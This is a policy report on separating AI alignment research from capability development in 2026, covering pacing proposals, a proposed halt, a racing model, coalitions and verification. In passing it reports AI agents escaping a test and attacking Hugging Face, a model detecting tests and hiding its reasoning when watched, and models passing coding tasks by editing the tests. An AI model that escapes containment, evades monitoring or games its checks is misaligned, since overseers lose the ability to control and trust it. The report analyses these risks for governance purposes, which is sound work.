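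More money might not speed up the work because some experiments take months, one idea depends on another, or there are too few experienced researchers. In that case, half of the work takes two and a half years whatever the budget, and doubling the funding shortens only the other half. The last row covers the case where AI systems do much of the alignment research, or where important failures appear only in newer models. Halving the speed of capability development then lengthens half of the alignment work from two and a half years to five.

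The result therefore depends on whether alignment research is short of money, time or better AI systems, and on how far behind it is. If 10,000 units of work remain instead of 5,000, neither policy is enough alone, even on the most favourable assumptions, but the two together get the methods ready a year early.

The calculation so far is based on capabilities advancing at a constant speed. Suppose instead that the speed doubles every year because AI systems do more and more of the research. The dangerous system then arrives in two years, and a doubled alignment field finishes six months too late. Halving the initial speed delays the system by nine months if the yearly doubling continues, while preventing the doubling delays it by a year without requiring anyone to go slower than they do now. This helps explain why most of the 2026 proposals concern recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which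 AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors.

In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three things a civilisation needs to be good at: making new levels of capability safe, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when safety requires it, which he calls capability restraint. A joint fund mainly helps with the first and the safety institutes' testing helps with the second, but neither gives anyone the ability to stop capability development.

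### The case for pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting capability development to a speed that alignment research and safeguards can match. In the original example, perfect pacing would delay the dangerous system from year three to year five. If funders also doubled the alignment budget, the delay would disappear, or fall to nine months if the extra money couldn't speed up half of the alignment work. Funding alignment research therefore shortens the delay that pacing requires, which gives governments that dislike slowing down an extra reason to fund it.

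The word "pacing" became common after employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text. The 1,224 original signatories warned that capabilities might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easy to do because it did not commit them to anything.

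In September some company leaders went further. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Scientist Warns AI Could Outpace Human Control, Calls For Slowdowns*, he hoped for more voluntary slowdowns until there were shared safety standards.

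A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow capabilities so that prevention could keep up. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if people used it to advance alignment. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises the three stages of his plan as independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with other states, including China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

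Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported Amodei but stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. Under his approach, capabilities still advance quickly, but more slowly than they could, because evaluations and monitoring take time. OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a written argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, before some of the training runs it expects to add a lot of capability, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. This leaves pacing to the developer's own judgement, and outsiders can't tell whether a safety case has ever stopped a run the company wanted to make.

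### What OpenAI asked governments to do

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Its detailed proposal, published twelve days later in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, is much more limited. It would have the United States lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models and for automated AI research.

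The standards could cover three areas, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*:

- how to measure progress towards RSI, including how much of a company's research AI systems do on their own;
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by people;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

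OpenAI proposes building on the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) notes that the proposal also refers to their international Network by its present name. Curi's *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (2026) reports that the institutes would help to set standards through the US centre for AI standards. None of these accounts mentions funding for the institutes to do alignment research. The arrangement would also rely heavily on the small American centre.

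The proposal is a weak form of restraint. OpenAI opposes fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, but the standards would not be licences or approvals, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. A developer could report under the standards that AI systems do 90% of its research and then raise the figure to 95%. Altman had made a bolder proposal in July for an American-led forum that could act as a check on the laboratories and guard against unsafe racing (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

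Still, nobody can pace development without knowing how fast it is going. A coalition of institutes could first contribute by measuring that speed, since most of the institutes already measure AI systems and few have the power to restrain anyone. They would need to examine companies' internal research, which is more intrusive than testing a finished model.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned the idea into principles for legislation. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, independent testers to check the models, and the government to be able to block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would have much the same access as employees. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could also stop the training of models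 above certain capability thresholds if they lacked matching safeguards.

The newest element is a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. This would slow fast research more than slow research. If each generation of models takes six months, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about nine months and cuts the speed by a third. If automation shortens the work to one month, the same wait cuts the speed by three-quarters. However good its models became, a company subject to that wait could produce at most about four generations a year. These figures assume that the company can't do useful work on the next model during the wait. That is unlikely, because it could still use its older models.

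OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, becomes relative to people. This is a stronger idea than measurement standards because it concerns where development should end up as well as how fast it goes.

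An October 2026 proposal by scientists for an international oversight body would restrict what AI systems can reach rather than how fast they improve. Such containment can give alignment research more time if it works. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so containment at that time was not good enough. Containment would also have to improve as AI systems get better at hacking, which is another race against capabilities.

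### What companies have done on their own

In August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing some of its work because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own framework (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests (Rodriguez, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, 2026). OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September and later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

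Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. It also moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and security. The British institute employs about that many people in total, although some of the staff Anthropic moved went to security. Slowing capability development can therefore free experienced staff who already know the systems and are hard to hire with public funding.

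These steps show that companies will make some sacrifice for safety when no law requires it, but the sacrifice was modest. A six-week delay is about 4% of the three years in the worked example, and it holds back the frontier by less than six weeks if other developers carry on.

Rodriguez's account of the Astra pause is less encouraging. In about half of the safety tests, Astra could tell that it was being tested, so good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The weeks of delay gave the company time to improve its safeguards, but they did not settle whether alignment had caught up, which matters most for pacing.

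Rodriguez also points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's restraint therefore depends partly on that of its least careful rival. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic. Anthropic hopes that a careful company at the frontier will shame or tempt others into better practices, but he thinks its presence there also encourages them to race.

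Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now leads the non-profit Alignment Research Center, thinks we should probably slow AI development now, until there is enough security and governance to slow it more sharply later. In lectures reproduced in Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The employees instead asked to build the means of slowing development first and decide later whether to use them.

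### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop capability progress until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they expect could take decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and that misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because societies accept nuclear power only under strict controls, and its risks are much smaller.

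The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Other powerful states could join the council later, and the coalition would recruit as many countries as possible. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that refused to join might face sanctions. The coalition would be very different from the Network of safety institutes, to which China does not belong. Institutes could supply some of the coalition's technical staff, but heads of government would decide whether to join.

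The agreement would ban training runs above one compute threshold and require approval for those above a lower one. Compute limits alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. A method that halves the compute needed would let a developer stay under the cap and still train a model that previously required twice as much. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including some work on AI algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify.

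Under the agreement, people could keep using existing AI systems, and small training runs would need no permission. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would give up some beneficial capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the enforcement tools could help authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will does not exist yet, and they include a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages.

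### Would a halt stop alignment research too?

The research ban would require officials to separate alignment research from capability research, which funders already find hard. RLHF and weak-to-strong training, for example, would have been hard to classify. A fund that misjudges such a project wastes a grant or causes some spillover. Under a ban, a cautious official might forbid useful alignment work, and a researcher who guessed wrong might break the law.

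Scher and colleagues say their restrictions are narrow, and much current alignment research would probably survive them. Theoretical work needs hardly any compute, and the trials in Chen and colleagues' study took only half an hour on one chip. If the chip performs 10^15 operations a second, such a trial uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, thousands of times less than the level at which the agreement would require approval. That comparison holds only if officials count the extra training but not the much larger amount of compute used to train the original model, so the wording of the rule would matter a great deal.

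A halt would make it harder to study failures that appear only in models more capable than today's. Researchers could spend years perfecting methods on old models without learning whether those methods work on new ones. Scher and colleagues, however, expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers at that point could not rely on building the next system to see what goes wrong, and would have only theory and work on weaker models.

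If problems appear gradually enough to catch and fix, a long halt would forgo a lot of useful evidence. Whether they will is probably the main disagreement between supporters of pacing and supporters of a halt. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. U.S. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders side with the halt and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

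In either case, restrictions only create time for alignment research, which somebody still has to do. A joint fund or laboratory would therefore be a natural addition to a halt. It might also employ some of the capability researchers whose projects the agreement had banned.

### The case against slowing

Slowing down delays the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Amodei raises this objection to his own argument. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the worked example, halving the speed of capability development delays the benefits of more powerful systems by three years, and many people could die as a result. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, therefore favour preparations that the United States would not regret if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. They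 think good preparation might even let capabilities advance faster and spread more widely than they do today.

Rodriguez replies that a slowdown need not take away anything people already have. If companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, businesses and scientists could still spend years finding new uses for the current ones. Those uses would reduce the loss from a slowdown but not eliminate it, since some cures may need systems that don't exist yet.

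Competition is a more serious problem for a country that slows down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might give the United States about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Slowing down has a similar result in the worked example. If the leading country halves its speed and a rival six months behind keeps going, the rival overtakes it after a year. The dangerous system then arrives after three and a half years instead of six, and the rival builds it. President Trump refuses to slow down for roughly this reason. A country that funds alignment research alone avoids this problem, because it still gets the full addition to research.

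The objection most relevant to separation is that people learn how to align AI systems by building more capable ones. OpenAI believes it needs AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment, and one of its main goals is to build an automated AI researcher and use it for this work. If this is right, slowing capabilities also slows alignment, as in the last row of the table. The automated studies by Wen, Chen and their colleagues give this view some support, since newer models did work that older ones probably could not have done.

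But those studies used existing models, which researchers could still use during a slowdown. In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a possible sweet spot in which AI systems can help a great deal with safety but cannot overpower humanity. Restraining capability development could prolong this period, giving the systems more time to work on alignment. But it is hard to know when development has reached the sweet spot or is about to leave it, particularly if models can tell when they are being tested.

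Anthropic has started a small experiment along these lines. For 14 days after it trains a new model, it does not use that model for research on the capabilities of the next one. According to La Nación, the rule covers only capability research, so the model could spend those two weeks on alignment. If a new model came every six months, the rule would slow development by about 7% at most. A 90-day version would give alignment research a much longer head start with each model. This would extend separation beyond budgets and institutions to the work AI systems do, although the value of their alignment research would still be limited by people's ability to check it.

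## Would rival states and companies join?

A developer that spends an extra month making its AI system safe may lose the lead to a rival that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. The model helps show when rivals would want a coalition, and whether shared alignment research would slow their race or speed it up.

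### Two teams in a race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

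A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works and 0 if any team's system causes a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both take every precaution, and neither knows how capable it or the other is, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team's expected payoff falls to about 0.4, which gives it a reason to cut its precautions too.

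The teams stop cutting precautions when the added risk of another small cut, ε, cancels its benefit. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when se/µ = 1/2, which gives a safety level of s = µ/(2e), or 0.5 in this example. Disaster then happens half the time, and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. Both teams would do better if both kept every precaution, but neither gains by restoring its precautions alone.

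With n teams, the safety level is µ/en, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas are longer when teams know something about capabilities. At µ = 1 they give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
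| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes an AI race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A coalition might do some of each, but an alignment-only laboratory would not reduce the number of teams, because the companies would keep racing outside it.

Information also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak gambles on lower safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind reduces safety to stay ahead. Safety institutes could therefore add to the danger by publishing test results, which show developers how close their rivals are. But developers today have a fair idea of what their own models can do, so the realistic comparison is between a race in which teams know only their own capability and one in which they know everyone's.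 In the table, publishing the results makes no difference to the risk at full enmity and lowers it at half enmity. But publishing can also raise the risk, for example from 33% to 42% with two hostile teams and µ = 2.

The model assumes a single race with a single winner, but a company that is six months behind today can still sell its models. It also assumes that safety always slows developers down, even though RLHF helped them get ahead. Some politicians do describe AI as a race with one winner, however. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI.

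### Would shared alignment research calm the race?

Armstrong and colleagues did not model shared alignment research, but a small change to their equations can represent it. Suppose jointly funded research halves the time each safety check takes, so a team's score becomes c − s/2, its capability minus half its safety level. Skipping safety checks then gains a team only half as much. In the example with two hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities, both return to full safety and the risk falls from 50% to zero. With five such teams, it falls from 80% to 60%.

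Now suppose the fund finds a method that prevents a fifth of all disasters without slowing the two teams down, but doesn't make any other precaution faster. Skipping a precaution is now less dangerous, so the teams cut their safety level from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 60%. If they had kept their safety level at 0.5, the risk would have fallen to 40%. In this example, a method like this makes the world safer only if it prevents more than half of all disasters. If the method doesn't work but the teams believe it does, they make the same cut and the risk rises to 75%.

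These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Economists have looked for the same behaviour in drivers who wear seat belts, and most later studies found that riskier driving offsets little of the added safety. AI developers must also worry about customers and regulators, unlike the teams in the model. Still, the calculation gives a fund a reason to prefer research that makes precautions quicker, such as automated audits, over research that makes it easier to do without them. It is also a good reason to fund tests of popular methods, like Baines and colleagues' study of midtraining, because overconfident developers take more risks in a race.

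### Which research could rivals share?

A government may want cheaper safety and still not want to work on it with a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of doing so:

- The research could make the most capable AI systems more capable, which matters most to a state that wants such gains for itself.
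- It could help a rival to catch up.
- It could reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They applied these criteria to four areas in which cooperation had started or had prominent supporters.

| Area | Example | What makes it easier or harder to share |
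|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Checking how much compute a training run used | Adds little capability, but inspectors may learn about a site's hardware and security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Mostly records what everyone already knows, but states may bend standards towards their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Helps almost any kind of AI work and is open to tampering |
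| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | May need secret information and can reveal how to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They did not rank the areas further, and they don't think rivals should avoid the harder ones. Each area has exceptions. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, so a state might keep such techniques secret. But tests for biased answers and general-purpose testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, reveal no military secrets.

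The method of analysis seems sound, but its conclusions are expert judgements, not measurements. They also depend on how rivals cooperate. Two states can write a benchmark together without seeing each other's models, but a joint test may require access to both states' models.

Alignment methods are not one of the four areas, so a coalition would have to apply the criteria itself. Theory meets them fairly easily because it has little spillover and needs no secret data. Much interpretability research does too, if both sides study a model whose weights are already public. New training methods are the hardest to share because they spill over most. Publishing them to everyone at once wouldn't fully solve this, since the state with the most compute could do the most with them. Work on monitoring AI agents falls in between. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly evaluate monitoring systems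 with less risk than evaluating the models themselves, but a detailed list of a monitor's blind spots would be useful to an attacker.

An alignment coalition would have a close precedent from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The Americans benefited because an accidental Soviet launch could have killed them. Early versions were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A state could share an alignment method with a rival it does not trust for the same reason, if it can explain the method just as easily without revealing its secrets.

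Scientists in rival countries already work together to some extent. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on safety. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

The widest agreement among researchers on what to study came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, representing universities, AI developers, governments and civil society. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the topics they agreed on into assessing an AI system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The organisers drew on earlier research agendas, including those of the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and revised the text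 through several rounds of comments.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from the staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU AI Office, India's technology ministry and Shanghai AI Lab. This group is wider than the Network of institutes, which includes neither India nor China. Bucknall and colleagues would call such an agreement coordination, in which the parties pursue common goals in parallel, rather than collaboration, in which they do the work together. Coordination may be enough for alignment research. If China and the United States each funded theoretical work from the same list of priorities and published it, both would benefit without sharing facilities or a budget, but the list doesn't oblige anyone to fund anything.

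### What governments have agreed to

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, at a meeting that France convened. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems in particular, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports the positions of four governments:

| Government | Speaker | Position |
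|---|---|---|
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Opposed a global regulatory body; countries should build their own expertise and share best practices |
| China | Fu Cong, ambassador to the UN | Wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation |
| United Kingdom | Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | Said governments can't leave public protection to technology companies |
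| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Wanted an international framework to regulate AI |

The American position would rule out most proposals to separate alignment research from capability development by restricting the latter, such as an international body that licenses training runs. It does not rule out a joint fund, because a fund would not regulate anyone. Kratsios prefers national institutions that share findings, and this would suit the parallel funding that the Singapore list makes possible. But his government has other reasons not to pay, since alignment research is not part of its AI centre's mandate.

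The same week, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

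The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides in the dialogue had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". An incident channel is a protocol, one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier for cooperation. Exchanging test methods belongs to a harder area, so its early place on the agenda is a little surprising.

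Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

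None of these accounts mentions joint research or money for it, and American chip policy is becoming more restrictive. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead". A joint laboratory that gave Chinese scientists time on American chips would conflict with this policy, but exchanging papers would not. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the dialogue at least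 has their regular attention.

### The Paris call and Britain's G20 year

France gathered a broader group of states on 9 November. The signatories of its Paris call promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misalignment and loss of control. They also promised to share information about serious incidents and to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers committed to having ways to shut down their models, even during training.

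The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits no money to research, though it gives the Network of institutes a role in making test results easier to compare. A repository of test results would be a useful public good, and it would cost little because the institutes run the tests anyway. But it would mostly help alignment researchers identify problems, and someone would still have to pay them to look for solutions.

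The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories of the Paris call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists only six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian list is probably older, since that page describes the call as open to new signatures. Four of the nine (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) belong to the Network. The companies that signed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

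The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent joined the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement. The criticism is fair, as the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026). Penalties would presumably have meant fewer signatures, and a research fund would need its members' money more than it would need penalties.

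Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Miliband promised to put AI at the centre of that presidency. Libnanews reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and wants progress on international standards and on using AI to address global problems. The reported plans do not include alignment funding.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its decisions need every member's consent, so it is very unlikely to agree to any limit on capability work. A voluntary fund for alignment research could avoid this problem, because Britain could announce it at the G20 summit with whichever members wanted to join. The British government would first have to explain why it let its own joint fund lapse after one round.

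### Would companies share?

Companies have a reason to help their rivals with safety that mostly doesn't apply to states. If one developer's model causes a disaster, governments may restrict every developer. American nuclear operators reasoned this way after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. AI companies would find this somewhat harder because they compete for customers, while most of the nuclear operators served separate regions.

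At the Security Council, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for common standards. Sam Altman wanted tests and risk assessments that countries could compare, and rapid reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei also called for better verification and an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons. Neither proposal, as the press reported it, included a fund for shared research.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also planned a standards body of their own. In the race model, common standards help if every developer follows them, because no one then gains by skipping precautions. They can also make safety cheaper, since each company no longer has to design its own tests. But setting standards doesn't fund research, and a standards body can require a good alignment method only after someone has found one.

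Antitrust law is one reason why companies might cooperate on research before they cooperate on slowing development. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, an American court could treat this as an illegal agreement to limit output, even if their motive was safety. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

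Joint research carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement to pace development. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, American courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition. Companies that notify the government of their venture would also owe only actual damages if they lost a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. They would still have to avoid discussing prices or release dates. Giving money to a public fund is safer still, because the companies need not agree on anything with one another. A government could remove the legal risk from pacing by ordering it, but no company can count on such an order.

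The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and nobody can enforce it in court. These measures might stop a company from quietly dropping its own precautions, but the reported terms include nothing about funding alignment research. Google and Meta signed this accord but not the Paris call, so their reluctance may have more to do with who is asking than with safety commitments themselves.

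### Could middle powers start without the two leaders?

Of these joint efforts by governments and companies, the Alignment Project is still the only one known to fund shared alignment research, and the US and Chinese governments contribute nothing to it. Middle powers, meaning influential states that don't lead in AI, would therefore lose little by starting without them. If Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom each paid £10 million a year, they would raise £70 million every year, more than two and a half times the Alignment Project's total funding. The United States and China would benefit without paying, but as the ten-state example showed, a group can gain from paying even when others don't.

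Some groundwork exists. In April 2026, France and Japan agreed on the importance of joint AI research and researcher exchanges, and on closer cooperation against the safety and security risks of AI models, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The agreement does not set aside money for alignment. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that in September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not join that call and organised its own two months later, which suggests that middle powers can have trouble coordinating too.

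Middle powers have more to offer than money. The British institute has experienced testers, and the Network used British and Singaporean software in its first joint test. Singapore has also brought Chinese and Western researchers together, which would be harder to do in Washington or Beijing. Several of the companies that signed the Paris call are based in middle powers, including Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Researchers could study those companies' models without asking the American government, though the results might not hold for the most capable systems.

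Middle powers also have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply materials and memory that AI developers need. In theory, these countries could ask for access to frontier models in return for continued supply. But the United States could retaliate in trade or defence, and in the race model more enmity makes everyone less careful. Offering developers a benefit is more promising. A developer that opened its models to the coalition's researchers could get an independent safety assessment that several governments accept, instead of going through a separate one in each country.

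Middle powers may be tempted to build a frontier model together instead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several European institutes, calls for pooling infrastructure, data and talent. Paris Peace Forum (2025) presents it as a way to protect states' sovereignty, competitiveness and security. Those goals are understandable for countries that depend on two foreign powers, but they differ from the goals of an alignment fund. In the race model, a third hostile team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67% when nobody knows anyone's capability. A careful multinational project might behave better than the model's teams do, and might even persuade others to join. An alignment fund, however, doesn't add a competitor, so the United States and China would have less reason to oppose it and could join later without giving up their own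 programmes.

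## Could members verify that the separation is kept?

Each member government will want to know whether the others comply. What it has to check depends on how strictly the coalition separates alignment research from capability research.

| Separation by | What members need to check | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Members pay, and the money goes to alignment research | Accounts and grant reports |
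| Institution | The joint body does not use its compute or results for capability work | Research plans, computer logs and reviewers |
| Restraint | No member secretly continues capability work that it promised to stop | Chip records, inspections and intelligence |

Money is the easiest thing to check, a laboratory's research is harder, and limits on capability work are the hardest. A joint fund needs only the first check, and a joint laboratory needs the first two. A coalition that runs a laboratory and also limits capability work needs all three.

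### Following the money

Any auditor can check whether a contribution has reached a fund's account, especially if each member owes a fixed amount. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, running costs would be paid this way, through contributions that the Executive Council assesses for its own members. Contributions of computing time are harder to value, because a cloud company may count hours at list price even if it could not have sold them. Recording chip-hours instead of pounds would avoid disputes over their value.

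An auditor can also match salaries and computing bills to a project, but the grant may free the recipient's own money for something else. Suppose a university department spends £1 million on alignment and £1 million on capabilities, and then wins £1 million from the fund for alignment. If it moves its own alignment money to capabilities, the fund's accounts will correctly show the grant being spent on alignment. But the department will still spend only £1 million on alignment, and its capability spending will have doubled. The fund could only discover this by looking at the department's whole budget before and after the grant.

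### Two training runs that look the same

Suppose a joint laboratory wants to stop AI models from cheating on programming tasks. During training, a model earns a reward when its code passes tests, and some models learn to pass by editing the tests. A researcher trains one copy of a model with the usual reward and a second copy with a penalty for editing the tests. Both runs use the same tasks and the same 64 chips for two days, and the training code differs by one line. The chips draw the same power, exchange the same amount of data and perform the same number of operations in both runs.

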